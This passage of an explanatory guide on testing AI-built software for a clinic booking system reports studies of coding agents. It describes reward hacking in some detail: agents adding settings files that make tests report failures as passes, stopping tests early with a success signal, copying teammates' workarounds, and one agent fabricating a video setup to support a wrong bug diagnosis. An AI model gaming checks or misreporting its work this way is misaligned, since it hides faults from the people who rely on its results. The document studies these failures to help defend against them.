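The final requirements were the same in all three cases, but agents that received them in stages had more chances to work on the program. Failure reports also led the models to process 47 percent more text. So the clinic shouldn't hold back requirements it already knows, but it makes sense to have the agent build one feature at a time and to test after each one.

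Given a failure report and up to two attempts at repair, agents fully corrected only 15.4 percent of the stages that had failed at first. When an agent did repair the requirement it was working on, another requirement was still unmet in 20.9 percent of cases. Of the requirements that had already worked, 11.4 percent failed a later check. The clinic will miss those failures if it tests only the latest change, so it needs to rerun the earlier tests after every change.

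Feng and colleagues also found that in 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agent had not tried what the user would do, or had tested an internal function or a stand-in instead. One agent tested a function that merges data, and the test passed while the running service still used the old code. On tasks that no model completed, 32.4 percent of failures came mainly from parts of the program that handled the same data inconsistently, like the booking site with two separate lists. The figure was 2.6 percent on tasks that some models completed.

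The benchmark is simpler than real work in that its requirements only accumulate. A real clinic also withdraws or changes policies, which makes some old tests wrong. On the other hand, the simulated user allowed only two repairs per stage, and a person who allowed more might get further.

### Whether workarounds spread between agents

In a large project, agents build on code that other agents wrote, and they may copy any workaround it contains. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained small models on programming tasks with a weak check until the models learned to fool it. One model usually added a settings file that made the testing software report failures as passes. Another usually stopped the tests early with a signal that meant success.

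The researchers then gave other models some of these programs as examples and asked them to solve different tasks. They counted a workaround only if the new program contained a known trick, passed the weak check and failed a strict one. The table shows how often models produced workarounds after seeing five examples.

| Model that saw the examples | Settings file | Early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
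| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The settings file probably spread more than the instruction to stop the program because it looks more like a normal part of a project. Hu and colleagues also had each model pass its programs to a fresh copy of itself, repeating this several times. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the workarounds, but on tasks that a model rarely solved honestly, workarounds often survived after the original source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, early stops became more common along the chain, and the justifications for them became more convincing. A review before delivery reduced workarounds, though separate reviewer models also rejected some honest programs.

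The first agents in that study had learned to cheat during training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used ordinary models on ImpossibleBench puzzles with one wrong test, and the instructions again forbade workarounds. Each agent could see a record of its teammates' submissions that labeled any program that passed the visible tests "accepted".

Of the agents that saw an accepted workaround, 94 percent wrote one too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Being told what counted as acceptable mattered even when agents saw no example. When lone agents were told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 30 of 68 used a workaround, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose instructions left out that sentence.

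Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 workarounds, 34 percent of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they arrived before anything was accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never used a workaround, and in all 84 cases where an accepted workaround was visible, it reported the faulty test instead.

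*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in a setting closer to ordinary work, with one agent and one small project. The project was an online shop with a function that adds sales tax. Two tests used a rate of 15 percent, but a third expected a price of 100 to become 116. In some runs, the code already contained a special case for another price, with a note that a colleague had approved it. In 200 runs of Claude Code with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the agent never added a special case for the faulty test.

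Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, not from old code. That fits Vaid's result with lone agents, but the difference could also come from the models, since Mawer used only recent Claude models. Those models don't always avoid workarounds, though. Sonnet 5.5 used them on 43 percent of Ghosh's puzzles with one wrong test. In Mawer's shop, the documentation stated the 15 percent rate, so the error was unusually easy to recognize. The experiments show that workarounds can spread, but the rate depends too much on the model and the situation for one figure to apply to all teams of agents.

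Mawer's other result is easier to act on. In 80 runs, the agent's code contained the old special case, and no agent removed it. Nobody had asked them to, and leaving unrelated code alone is often right, but old workarounds can then stay in a project for years. A test that checks the 15 percent tax rule on every price from 0.01 to 1.00 finds this one, because it fails at 0.07, where the special case returns 0.09 instead of 0.08.

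Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The clinic should also keep rejected programs out of the folders that other agents read. Vaid did not test whether this stops the spread, but it takes little effort.

### Dividing the testing effort

Nobody can test everything in a large system equally well. The clinic can decide where to put its effort in six steps:

1. List what patients and staff can do. Work from the request, because the code may leave something out.
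2. For each item, write down the worst result of a mistake and whether the clinic could undo it.
3. Write a full user-level test for anything serious or hard to undo, including attempts at forbidden acts.
4. Write a rule for anything that depends on many possible values, such as prices and dates.
5. Sample the combinations, starting with features that should share data.
6. Give a person whatever no assertion can settle.

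For the booking system, the result might look like this:

| Behaviour | Main check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Booking, paying, moving, cancelling and refunds | Full test in a browser, including the charge in the trial payment account | After every change |
| One patient trying to see or cancel another's appointment | Full test of the forbidden act | After every change |
| Late fees and cancellation deadlines | Rules for generated prices and dates, including nights when the clocks change | After every change |
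| Combinations of the 50 features | Nine tests for all pairs, plus random sequences | Every night |
| Staff reports and rarely used settings | A different random selection each time | Every week |
| Whether patients understand the terms, and cases the policy doesn't cover | A person | Before each release |

Running 20 full tests of 30 seconds each takes ten minutes. That is short enough to run them all after every change, so the clinic doesn't have to guess which features a change might affect.

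When choosing which combinations to test, it helps to identify features that depend on the same information. Suppose 12 of the 50 features use the date of an appointment. They form 66 pairs and 220 triples, and testing all of these at one second each takes less than five minutes. The list of shared information should come from the clinic's staff rather than the code. In the booking site with two lists, booking a room and checking for free rooms would have looked unrelated in the code.

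Random sequences can test order as well, which the nine tests ignore:

```python
def test_random_sequence(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    for _ in range(500):
        action = rng.choice(ACTIONS)
        action(rng)
        assert no_double_bookings()
        assert charges_match_payments()
```

`ACTIONS` lists 50 things that patients and staff can do. The test performs 500 actions chosen at random from this list and checks two rules after each one. The seed makes the sequence repeatable, so an agent can reproduce a failure. Running the test with new seeds after the agent has finished makes it a hidden test.

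One run has about an 18 percent chance of including one particular action directly followed by another particular action, and 20 runs raise that chance to about 98 percent. The test should use only a few appointments, because otherwise the two actions will usually affect different appointments. A system that refused every booking would also pass, so this test doesn't replace the full tests.

Human time is the scarcest resource, so people should check where a mistake would be serious and automatic evidence is weak, using the real system when they can. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex named the wrong change and produced a video in which the feature worked before that change and failed after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had filmed an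 artificial setup built to show the failure.

The clinic's manager could do something similar by picking 20 real bookings each week and checking whether each patient saw and paid what they should have. A sample this small will probably catch a fault that affects one booking in ten but miss one that affects one in a hundred, so it can't replace the tests for rare but serious problems.

Patients will find some faults before the tests do. Each should become a full test or a rule, and checking why the existing tests missed it can show what else needs testing. For example, if the fault involved a moved appointment and a refund, the staff may have left refunds off the list of features that depend on the appointment's date, and other combinations with refunds need tests too.
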